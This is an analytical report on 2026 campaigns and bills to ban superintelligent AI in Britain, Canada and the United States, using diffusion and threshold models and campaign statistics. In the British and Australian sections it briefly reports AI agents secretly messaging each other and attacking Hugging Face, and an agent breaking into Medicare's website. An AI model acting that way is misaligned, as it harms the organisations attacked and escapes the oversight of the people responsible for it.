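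It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state *critical* if its absence compromises the norm's purpose. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. By that standard, if 64 countries with no frontier developers banned superintelligence, none of the critical states would have joined. Supporters can reply that the landmine norm spread even though the United States refused the treaty, and Petrova argues that great-power opposition can help a new norm take off. But a landmine ban protects people in the countries that observe it even if other countries stay out, whereas a superintelligence ban protects nobody if a country outside it builds a system that escapes control.

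A norm on superintelligence may also be harder to establish. According to Finnemore and Sikkink's review of earlier research, campaigns do best when the rule is clear and the conduct it targets causes innocent people bodily harm through a short causal chain. Human extinction would harm innocent people, but the chain from a training run to extinction is long and disputed, and bills define superintelligence differently.

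Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how fragile a cascade can be. His main example was a riot, but the model also applies to parliaments. Suppose ten parliaments would each ban superintelligence once a certain number of others had. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, which needs nine. The first parliament's ban leads the second to act, their two bans lead the third to act, and eventually all ten do. But if the second parliament needed two others instead of one, only the first would act.

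If the parliament that needed one other ban before acting now needs two, the first parliament still acts, but no other is willing to follow after only one ban, so the process stops there. The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6, and the number of bans has fallen from ten to one. An observer who saw only the results would probably conclude that the first group of countries was keen on a ban and the second hostile to it.

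A rising count of bans is therefore not enough to show momentum. After five parliaments have acted, a sixth will follow if its threshold is five but not if it is six, and we can't tell which from the count. A campaign that claims momentum should be able to name the legislature it expects to act next and explain what that legislature is waiting for. General goodwill isn't enough either. If ten parliaments would each act once one other had, their average threshold is only 1, but none acts because none will go first. Even ten bans don't prove that one led to another, because ten parliaments with thresholds of 0 would all act independently.

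The model can also help campaigners decide where to focus. In the stalled example, two parliaments have a threshold of 2. If campaigners persuade either of them to act without waiting for others, all ten eventually act. If they instead persuade the most reluctant parliament to lower its threshold from 9 to 3, nothing changes. Unlike the parliaments in the model, real legislatures don't give every foreign law equal weight, and a vote in the US Congress would presumably influence others more than a vote in a small country. Real legislatures can also repeal laws they have passed.

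### Evidence from climate laws

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than smoking is, because it also involves national laws on a global danger. The number of climate laws in major economies grew from fewer than 40 in 1997 to almost 500 at the end of 2013. *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?* (Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins, 2015) examined how much of this growth came from influences abroad. It analysed 419 laws that 63 countries had passed by the end of 2012, using a dataset compiled with GLOBE International, a legislators' organisation.

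The model estimates how many climate laws a country passes in a given year. The predictors include the total number of laws all other countries had passed by the previous year, whether the country had recently hosted the annual UN climate conference, and domestic conditions such as income and democracy. Country effects account for lasting differences between countries, and year effects account for anything that affects all countries in the same year, such as advances in climate science.

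Fankhauser and colleagues read the positive coefficient on foreign laws (0.159, with a standard error of 0.061) as strong evidence of diffusion, but it could have another explanation. The number of laws passed by other countries equals the total for all countries minus the country's own. In any one year the total is the same for everyone, so the year effects absorb it, leaving only differences in how many laws each country has already passed. A positive coefficient on other countries' laws is therefore equivalent to a negative coefficient on a country's own earlier laws. Countries with few laws may have been catching up because they learned from the leaders, or the leaders may have slowed down because they had already legislated. *The political economy of passing climate change legislation*, a companion paper by the same researchers on domestic causes, found that a country's previous legislation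 was an important influence on whether it passed more.

The result also varies between groups of countries. Among those without binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the coefficient was 0.142 with a standard error of 0.093. That is not statistically significant, although the paper's conclusion describes the effect as significant in every group.

The finding on international events is easier to interpret. Countries that hosted the annual climate conference passed about twice as many laws as otherwise expected in the conference year and the two years after it (coefficient 0.680, standard error 0.237), though the estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 1.2 to 3.1 times as many. Governments might volunteer to host when they already have laws on the way, so Fankhauser and colleagues also checked the two years before each conference and found no significant increase.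 That makes a real effect more plausible, though few countries have hosted, and nearly all of those were advanced democracies. Campaigners for AI limits might reasonably concentrate on the host of the next AI summit, but the effect may not carry over, because the climate conferences take place under a treaty that every country in the sample had signed, and AI summits have no comparable treaty.

Binding obligations may have mattered too. From 2006 to 2009, countries with Kyoto targets passed an average of 0.87 climate laws a year, compared with 0.50 in other countries. The difference was smaller but still significant from 2002 to 2005, and it was not significant before 2002 or after 2009. These are simple averages, and the countries with targets were also generally richer.

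The study counts weak and strong laws equally and does not measure what they achieved. Its dataset also leaves out repeals, including Canada's in 2012 and Australia's in 2014, so the study could not have detected whether one country's repeal encouraged another's.

### When one campaign harms another

A success abroad can make a campaign harder, because legislators may decide to *free ride*, benefiting from another country's action without acting themselves. Fankhauser and colleagues argue that diffusion outweighed this temptation in climate policy, but their estimate covers only the net effect, and its weaknesses apply here too. The temptation would be greatest after an American ban on superintelligence, which would remove most of the danger for other countries without requiring anything of them. A Canadian ban would give them much less to free ride on.

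A modest law can also reduce demand for a stronger one. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) examined whether city smoking laws made state laws more likely, by building momentum, or less likely, by relieving pressure for them. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, local laws led to state laws where states had professional legislatures and strong networks of health advocates. National AI laws might likewise build support for a treaty in some countries and let governments in others say the matter is settled.

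Foreign pressure can also backfire. Putnam noted that it can provoke resentment at home, especially when it comes from a country that people regard as an adversary. An appeal from British MPs might therefore help an American senator who favours limits, but the same appeal from Chinese legislators might embarrass that senator. Even a friendly appeal lets opponents call the local campaign foreign, and that charge is easier to make if an international organisation started the campaign.

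Failure abroad can also discourage legislators. In the original example of ten parliaments, suppose the one with a threshold of 4 votes its bill down. Only four parliaments have acted by then and the next needs five, so the remaining five never act, even if their views on AI haven't changed.

The more likely a bill was to fail anyway, the less its failure should discourage legislators in other countries. Suppose those legislators think there is a 50% chance that a ban is politically viable, and that a private member's bill fails 90% of the time if the ban is viable and 99% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a failure should lower their estimate only to about 48%. If they mistake it for a government bill, which might fail only 30% of the time when the ban is viable, their estimate falls to about 23%. These numbers are invented, but the mistake is likely, because policymakers often rely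 on whatever foreign cases come to mind and seldom know another parliament's procedures. A campaign that publicises a bill's introduction around the world therefore risks discouraging legislators elsewhere if it doesn't also explain that most such bills fail.

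## What have campaigns among lawmakers produced so far?

By December 2026, campaigners had found sponsors for bills to ban superintelligence in the British Parliament and both houses of the US Congress, but none of the bills had become law. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers had backed a statement asking for an international ban. ControlAI wrote the British bill and published the Canadian statement. It is also the source of most figures for briefings and supporters, and it uses those figures to appeal to donors. Outsiders can check the number of supporters because ControlAI publishes their names, but they can't easily check the number of briefings.

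### Britain: briefings, debates and an amendment

In November 2024, ControlAI began writing to every British lawmaker without an introduction, asking for a meeting and then for public support. The campaign asked them to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. Miotti, posting on the forum LessWrong as Andrea (2026), reports that more than 110 MPs and peers had backed it by January 2026. About half of those ControlAI briefed supported the campaign. By August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its website, put the British total at over 125, fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. The supporters include Viscount Camrose, a Conservative former minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds.

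One in two is a high rate for a cold approach. But lawmakers who agreed to meet were probably more open to the argument than colleagues who never replied, so ControlAI can't expect to win over half of the rest. Miotti says lawmakers often arrived knowing nothing about the risk and left as supporters, but gives no figure.

ControlAI also credits its supporters with two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and the risk of extinction. Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, was due to lead a later debate in the Commons on 19 November 2026. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Lake planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI and for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". A backbench debate like this puts an argument on the record but doesn't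 oblige ministers to act.

Campaigners also tried to add their demands to legislation already before Parliament. In March 2026 Miotti reported that one of ControlAI's supporters had proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to define superintelligent AI as a security threat. ControlAI's page about its British work describes what may be the same amendment, which more than ten MPs backed. It would have let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI doesn't claim that Parliament adopted it.

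Peers later proposed other AI amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Tarassenko's amendment would give statutory powers to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The amendments were partly a response to an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 attacked another company, Hugging Face. An incident like that could have prompted amendments even if nobody had briefed the peers.

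### The Sobel bill

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI had drafted the bill and published it by 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The version Sobel introduced may differ in detail from the draft described here.

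ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage British security because it can defeat, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is, which avoids having to compare machines with people, but a developer could hardly test for these abilities before building the system. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of *precursor*.

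*Resources* are inputs such as computing power. The largest providers would have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and, as far as the providers know, for what purpose. *Skills* are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence, and the draft lists four: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. *Accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft lists one, automated AI research, and would make pursuing it a crime.

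Suppose a company in London trains a model that is materially better at breaking into computer networks. The draft presumes that the company ran a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. To convict it of recklessness, a prosecutor would still have to show that it hadn't properly considered the risk, or that it had gone ahead when a reasonable company with the same knowledge would have stopped. If the company had ignored the government's prescribed precautions, that would normally be enough to prove recklessness.

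Miotti presents the ban as narrow, leaving AI in general alone. The clauses on skills make that doubtful for frontier models. A model that gets better at programming will often get better at hacking too, and the draft requires ministers to cover abilities that carry over in this way. It also requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk, so the ban's effect would depend on the regulations ministers wrote. Strict regulations could stop companies from training new general-purpose frontier models in Britain.

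The clause on automated research could affect work that companies already do. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models now write their own internal code. The draft allows automated research if a person approves the goals and methods before each major stage, but makes it a crime for a company to let a system choose its own experiments and carry out much of the research.

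Individuals could face up to life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Ministers could also stop a developer's work for six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule, when one of the four skills approached a level that threatened national security. The draft still needs legal corrections. For instance, its clause on fines for ignoring the precautions cites the wrong subsection.

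All these offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. A company that trains superintelligence entirely in Texas commits no crime under the bill, so a separate part requires the home secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, with inspections, enforcement and measures to induce countries outside it to join. The home secretary must also convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament. Ministers would meet their duty by trying, even if the negotiations failed, but they would have to publish their negotiating aims.

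### The government's answer

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

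The letter asked for more than ControlAI's earlier statement, which may be one reason why only about 70 lawmakers signed it while 125 supported the campaign. A lawmaker can call superintelligence a threat to national security and still think a criminal ban is the wrong response. ControlAI also had far less time to collect signatures for the letter.

The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November. MPs probably did not debate it that day, because six days later Davies called Lake's debate the first of its kind in the Commons chamber. Without government support, the bill has little chance of becoming law.

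The government's language has changed more than its position on a ban. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a government spokesperson in the Lords, wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the possibility deserved to be taken seriously. It also records that another minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave an MP the same answer three weeks later. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that controlling it would be the main goal of Britain's G20 year. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027.

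Burnham's four proposed safeguards are human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He therefore agreed to raise AI in the forum the signatories had suggested, but not to seek the ban they wanted. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because Burnham had also heard from the AI Security Institute, which believes AI could become too capable for humans to control, and from the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

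### Canada

ControlAI says that its work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Miotti and a colleague from ControlAI testified, as did researchers and campaigners from other organisations, including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The committee might have taken up the subject without the campaign.

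A campaign statement followed in June 2026. It compares the danger of extinction from superintelligence to that from nuclear war, and calls on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. This implies some form of inspection, but the statement doesn't specify who would inspect or what would happen to a country that refused inspection. It calls protection from superintelligence "at home and abroad" a national security priority, but proposes no Canadian offence or limit on computing power. A signatory therefore commits to much less than a supporter of Sobel's bill.

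The signatories come from rival parties. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* names seven senators, four Conservatives, an independent and three Liberal MPs, including the former environment minister Steven Guilbeault. It also names Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs. That makes 16 people, while ControlAI counts more than 30 Canadian supporters. Much of the difference may be the Bloc members Champoux signed for. A party's collective backing could matter more than individual signatures if the party later votes together, but it is weaker evidence of how many members have considered the issue for themselves.

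The Canadian government has since endorsed measures milder than a ban. On 21 September, Prime Minister Mark Carney joined a call by 22 political leaders for mandatory testing of frontier models and common standards.

### The United States

By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices. Meetings with offices are often with staff, so this figure isn't comparable with the number of lawmakers briefed elsewhere. The organisation's August totals included no American supporters, and in Washington the bill came first.

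Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later.

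Unlike the British bill, the House bill combines a permanent ban with a pause. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that could change each year. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. That is easily within reach of a large company but not of a university department.

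During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further for a particular use) a covered system, or deploy one that its developer hadn't yet released. The pause would therefore affect businesses that adapt large models as well as the companies that build them. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, with no fixed end date. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and writing weak rules.

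The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The Standard's account of the House bill is narrower, covering AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields. A system that only equals people at many kinds of work would therefore fall under the summary's wording but not under The Standard's.

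Some people might argue that such a system already exists. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term often used for AI that matches people across most tasks. If a court agreed with him and applied the summary's definition, Astra would be illegal. The sponsors say they want to stop companies from building machines humans can't control, but the summary's first test doesn't mention control.

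*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes a bill under which individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which it compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Such tools would be much more effective if used by the United States than by Britain, because American companies dominate the design of advanced chips.

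Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both bills were still in committee in November. After Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, asked her party to make a pause, regulation and a ban its priorities from the first day of the new Congress. She later said that action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Sanders spoke about the subject again in the Senate on 2 December. Bills that haven't passed expire when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

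The named sponsors are all Democrats apart from Sanders, and President Trump opposes the whole approach. At the United Nations in September, he rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", Global News reported. Other critics argue that limits would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Sanders replies that avoiding the most dangerous AI will require cooperation with China, just as nuclear arms control required cooperation with the Soviet Union.

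### The texts compared

| | Sobel bill (UK) | Campaign statement (Canada) | Sanders and Casar bills (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would prohibit | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK; automated AI research | Developing superintelligence, through an international regime | Developing or deploying superintelligence; most work on systems above 10²⁵ operations until a new department sets rules |
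| Definition of superintelligence | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state's authorities | AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity (sponsors' summary) |
| International clause | Home secretary must seek a worldwide ban, hold or co-host ministerial meetings twice a year and report annually | Canada should negotiate a "trust but verify" regime | US policy would be to seek agreements, work with allies and use export controls |
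| Author | ControlAI | ControlAI (publisher) | Sanders credits scientists, whom he doesn't name |
| Party support | Labour sponsor; the letter backing it also has Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP signatories | Liberal, Conservative and Bloc Québécois MPs, an independent MP, senators | Democrats and Sanders, an independent |
| Status | Second reading due on 13 November 2026; government opposed | Published; binds nobody | In committee; expire in January 2027 unless passed |

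### Germany, Australia and the European Parliament

ControlAI has used the same approach in Germany, where it had one employee in early 2026. In the first two months of the year, the number of lawmakers it had briefed in Canada and Germany together rose from about 50 to more than 100. By August it reported supporters in Canada but none in Germany. It also listed no signatories or bills in Australia or the European Parliament, though legislators there may still have acted with other groups or on their own. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI said in September it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but doesn't name the countries.

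The Australian government had its own reason to act on AI. In September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into the website of Medicare, the public health insurer, that June. He set up a task force to review how Australia responds to such incidents.

### Did the campaigns influence one another?

Shared wording links the British and Canadian campaigns. The March amendment in London defined the technology by its ability to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and the Canadian statement uses the same phrase. ControlAI published the Canadian text and worked with the supporter who submitted the British amendment, so it almost certainly supplied the wording in both countries.

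A common author doesn't mean that British lawmakers influenced Canadian ones, and ControlAI's account gives no example of a Canadian MP signing because British MPs had. ControlAI's experience in Britain presumably helped it approach Canadians, and an impressive list of British names may have helped persuade them. Miotti calls Britain a "proof of concept" and says the early results elsewhere show that the method works across borders, but the German results suggest that briefings don't produce public support equally quickly everywhere.

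The American case is less clear. Sanders and Casar announced their bill five days before Sobel introduced his, so his speech can't have prompted theirs. The British bill probably wasn't a response to the American one either, since ControlAI was already inviting MPs to introduce its bill when it had only about 100 British supporters, well before its August total. Miotti describes Sobel's bill as the world's first to prohibit superintelligence, which is correct if one goes by when bills were introduced rather than announced.

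Miotti also says that ControlAI had shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties over the preceding months. He doesn't say whether Sanders or Casar received it. The draft, as he describes it, would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue, whereas the American bill would temporarily stop most work on advanced systems. Both definitions describe a machine that overcomes a government, but in different words. ControlAI may have helped to put a ban on the agenda in Washington, but there is no good evidence that it shaped the bill.

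Some of the same experts appear in several countries. David Krueger, an AI researcher, testified in Ottawa and endorsed the Canadian statement. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, endorsed it too, and Sanders cites his warnings in Washington. Shared advice or shared events could also explain the similar demands. The sponsors of the American bill cite OpenAI's runaway agents, and Lake cited AI systems that hacked companies and breached government systems.

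### National lists and a leaders' statement

In its accounts of its work, ControlAI mentions no text signed jointly by lawmakers from several countries and no body that brings its supporters together. Its British and Canadian supporters are on separate lists, each attached to a national demand. Miotti mentions an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the signatories he names are former American officials and advisers, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Individual legislators may have signed it too, but the letter didn't commit lawmakers to act together in their parliaments.

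National leaders have already produced a joint text. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it, and Carney joined. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists the leaders of Germany, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa among the other signatories, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The signatories ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and bring governments together when AI crosses defined thresholds. Some signatories also sit in their national parliaments, but they signed as heads of government.

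Campaigners who wanted a joint text for lawmakers would first have to agree on what it prohibits. Sanders and Casar's summary would count a model that matches people at most office work as superintelligence and ban anyone from building it, even if the model couldn't defeat a police force. ControlAI's British draft would not count that model as superintelligence, although the company that trained it might still break the draft's rules on precursors. A British MP and an American senator could therefore both promise to support a ban on superintelligence and then disagree about whether the model was legal.

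## Do lawmakers' signatures lead to laws?

The lawmakers who signed ControlAI's British statement didn't promise to vote for anything, so the list could grow for years without changing the law. In 2026, Effective Altruism Forum user lgonza and a co-author made the most detailed attempt so far to judge ControlAI's work in the UK, comparing it with eight other British campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and had a chance to comment on the draft. The two disclose the conflict of interest and ask readers for criticism.

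They conclude that ControlAI's outreach is among the fastest and most efficient they found in recent British politics. They also think that funding it further would probably be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Their figures are relevant to the first conclusion, but the second also depends on how much signatures help change the law, which they leave open.

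### How fast the campaign recruited

ControlAI had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after 16 months by lgonza's count, or 7.8 a month. About three of its staff were briefing politicians. The People's Pledge, a campaign launched in 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, won the support of 87 MPs in about a year, or 7.3 a month. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth ran from 2005 for a climate law, won the support of 412 in three and a half years, or 9.8 a month.

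Small changes to the dates alter this ranking. ControlAI says it began briefing lawmakers in November 2024, so the period could be as long as 18 months and the rate as low as 6.9 a month. The Big Ask's true rate was probably much higher than 9.8. Its 412 MPs signed an early day motion, which MPs sign to show support and which lapses when the parliamentary session ends. The next session began about 18 months after the campaign's launch. If all 412 signed the same motion before then, the rate was about 23 a month.

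| Campaign | Signatories | Signatories a month | MPs among them | Share of the Commons | What they signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 7.8 | About 46 | 7% | A statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 7.3 | 87 | 13% | Support for an EU referendum |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 9.8 | 412 | 64% | An early day motion |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 3.7 | 192 | 30% | Support for a specific climate and nature bill |

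ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which can't pass a law for the whole UK. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 MPs had signed. ControlAI recruited 2.9 MPs a month, the same rate as Zero Hour, a small climate group that lgonza describes as about half as fast.

Recruitment may have slowed since. Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125" supporters on 30 July. But campaigns often publish rounded totals, and the May elections in Scotland and Wales may have removed some signatories from office.

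Whether ControlAI was more efficient than Zero Hour depends on how many people each campaign employed to work on Parliament. ControlAI gained 31 signatories a year for each such employee. Zero Hour gained about 45 a year per employee if it had one, or about 22 if it had two, and lgonza gives the number as "~1-2". Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters who could press their own MPs, and nobody has estimated what their time was worth.

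### What the 48.5% leaves out

Of the politicians who met ControlAI and had not already backed its campaign, 48.5% went on to sign. This rate excludes anyone who signed without a meeting or never replied to ControlAI's letters. Measured against all members of the two Houses, the success rate is about 7%.

The meetings can't easily account for the whole list either. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. Even if every one had been with a politician who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures, leaving more than a third of the 125 to come from elsewhere. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatories. The rest may have answered ControlAI's letters directly or heard about the statement from colleagues.

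### Different campaigns, different promises

lgonza and the co-author chose the eight campaigns for their variety of method, size, political context and demands, and describe them all as well known and relatively successful. That sets a high standard for speed. But the sample can't show how often a campaign with 125 supporters goes on to change the law, because it leaves out campaigns that gathered names and then faded away.

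Two of the eight didn't recruit parliamentarians. Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors. Others are hard to compare because of their age. Results UK, a development charity, has worked with Parliament for 40 years, and the Conservative Environment Network has spent 15 years building a group of Conservative MPs. Dividing their membership by their age gives a low yearly rate, but we can't tell from it how quickly they grew in their first 16 months.

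The promises differ too. lgonza calls signing an early day motion a low commitment in the text but rates the Big Ask's demand "moderate-high" in a table. Zero Hour's supporters backed a particular bill, so voters could check the text their MP had endorsed. ControlAI's signatories agreed that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". lgonza rates this as a high commitment because signatories publicly call for specific and somewhat controversial regulation on a technically complex subject, and MPs do risk some ridicule by warning about extinction. But Labour MPs who sign are asking their own party's government to keep a promise, and the statement doesn't mention a ban or specify which systems the regulation should cover or what it should require.

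lgonza also argues that ControlAI started with none of the advantages that the other campaigns had, such as founders from inside Parliament or famous early supporters. This is too strong, since the statement opens by citing warnings from Nobel laureates and the heads of leading AI companies.

### Two climate campaigns and one climate law

The Big Ask is the best example of signatures that came before a law. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the campaign's coalition. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

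Zero Hour had a different result. By January 2025, Zero Hour's *So, what's next for the CAN Bill campaign?* counted 191 sitting MPs as supporters of its Climate and Nature Bill, which would have created new legally binding targets. Nadia Whittome, a Labour co-sponsor, told the Commons that 90 of the bill's supporters were Labour members, as Hansard (2025) records. The Liberal Democrat MP Roz Savage had won a high place in the ballot for private members' bills, which guaranteed the bill a debate. Alex Sobel, who later introduced the superintelligence bill, had sponsored an earlier version, according to Zero Hour's *Yes we CAN!*

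BBC's *Climate and Nature Bill falls as MPs vote to end debate* reports that when the bill was debated on 24 January 2025, the government won a motion to end the debate by 120 votes to seven. Savage had agreed not to press for a vote on the bill itself in return for talks with ministers. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Climate and Nature Bill* gives two later dates for resuming the debate, the second being 29 May 2026. But private members' bills lapse when a session of Parliament ends, and a new session opened on 13 May. On the same day, Zero Hour (2026) announced that it would stop relying on a single bill, because reintroducing the same text and expecting a different outcome "will not work".

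The campaign did win some concessions. Zero Hour's *Climate and Nature Bill* lists, among others, a new annual statement to Parliament on climate and nature and an agreement between two official advisory bodies. These are much weaker than the duties in the bill, and the list is the campaign's own account of its influence.

Government backing was the clearest difference between the two cases. Ministers adopted the Big Ask's demand as a bill of their own, so it had parliamentary time and a majority behind it. They didn't adopt Zero Hour's demand, and Downing Street argued against it by saying that the UK already had legally binding targets, including those in the Climate Change Act 2008, which the Big Ask had campaigned for.

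Labour also had less reason in 2025 than in 2006 to fear that the Conservatives would outdo it on climate. In 2006 David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, was courting voters who cared about the environment and called for a climate bill himself, so Labour stood to lose credit by delaying. In 2025 the Conservatives' front-bench spokesman, Andrew Bowie, opposed Zero Hour's bill, although two Conservative backbenchers supported it. He objected to the role it gave to a citizens' assembly and warned of higher energy prices. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, but they won't create this kind of pressure on a government unless a party's leaders take up the demand.

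It's hard to say how much the 412 signatures contributed to the 2008 act, because the letters, the coalition and the rivalry between the parties also created pressure for it. lgonza concedes that briefings may not be the best method overall, because the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, which achieved more than ControlAI has, also mobilised the public.

### The odds for a private member's bill

Between 2010 and 2024, backbench MPs and peers introduced 2,516 private members' bills, of which 110 (4.4%) became law, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. The success rate varies greatly by type of bill. The table adds up the yearly figures in the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)*.

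| Type of bill | Introduced, 2010–24 | Became law | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot bill (for 20 MPs who win a lottery each session) | 220 | 83 | 38% |
| Presentation bill (no debate when the MP introduces it) | 971 | 17 | 1.8% |
| Bill from the House of Lords | 523 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Ten-minute-rule bill | 806 | 5 | 0.6% |

Sobel's superintelligence bill is a ten-minute-rule bill. None of the 254 bills of this type introduced between the 2019 and 2024 elections became law. Savage's was a ballot bill, the type with the best chance, and the government still stopped it.

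The government rarely has to defeat such a bill in a vote. Speeches have no time limit, so opponents can keep talking until the sitting ends. Supporters can try to force a decision with a closure motion, but at least 100 MPs have to vote for it, usually on a Friday, when many members are in their constituencies. Zero Hour had almost 200 supporters on paper, and ControlAI had fewer than 50. Bills that need new public spending also require a resolution that only a minister can propose.

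The 0.6% success rate probably makes ten-minute-rule bills look less useful than they are. The Hansard Society describes them as policy aims that MPs put into legislative language to secure a speaking slot, which means many sponsors never expected to change the law directly. A bill that fails can still lead ministers to act. In 2018 a single MP, Christopher Chope, blocked a private member's bill against upskirting (taking photographs under someone's clothing without consent), and the government then introduced its own. Mary Creagh, the minister who answered Savage's debate, recalled that after her election she withdrew a bill on children's food because she knew the government was going to carry out its aims. The government was willing to legislate in both cases, but it has said it won't support a ban on superintelligence.

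### Do signatories vote as they signed?

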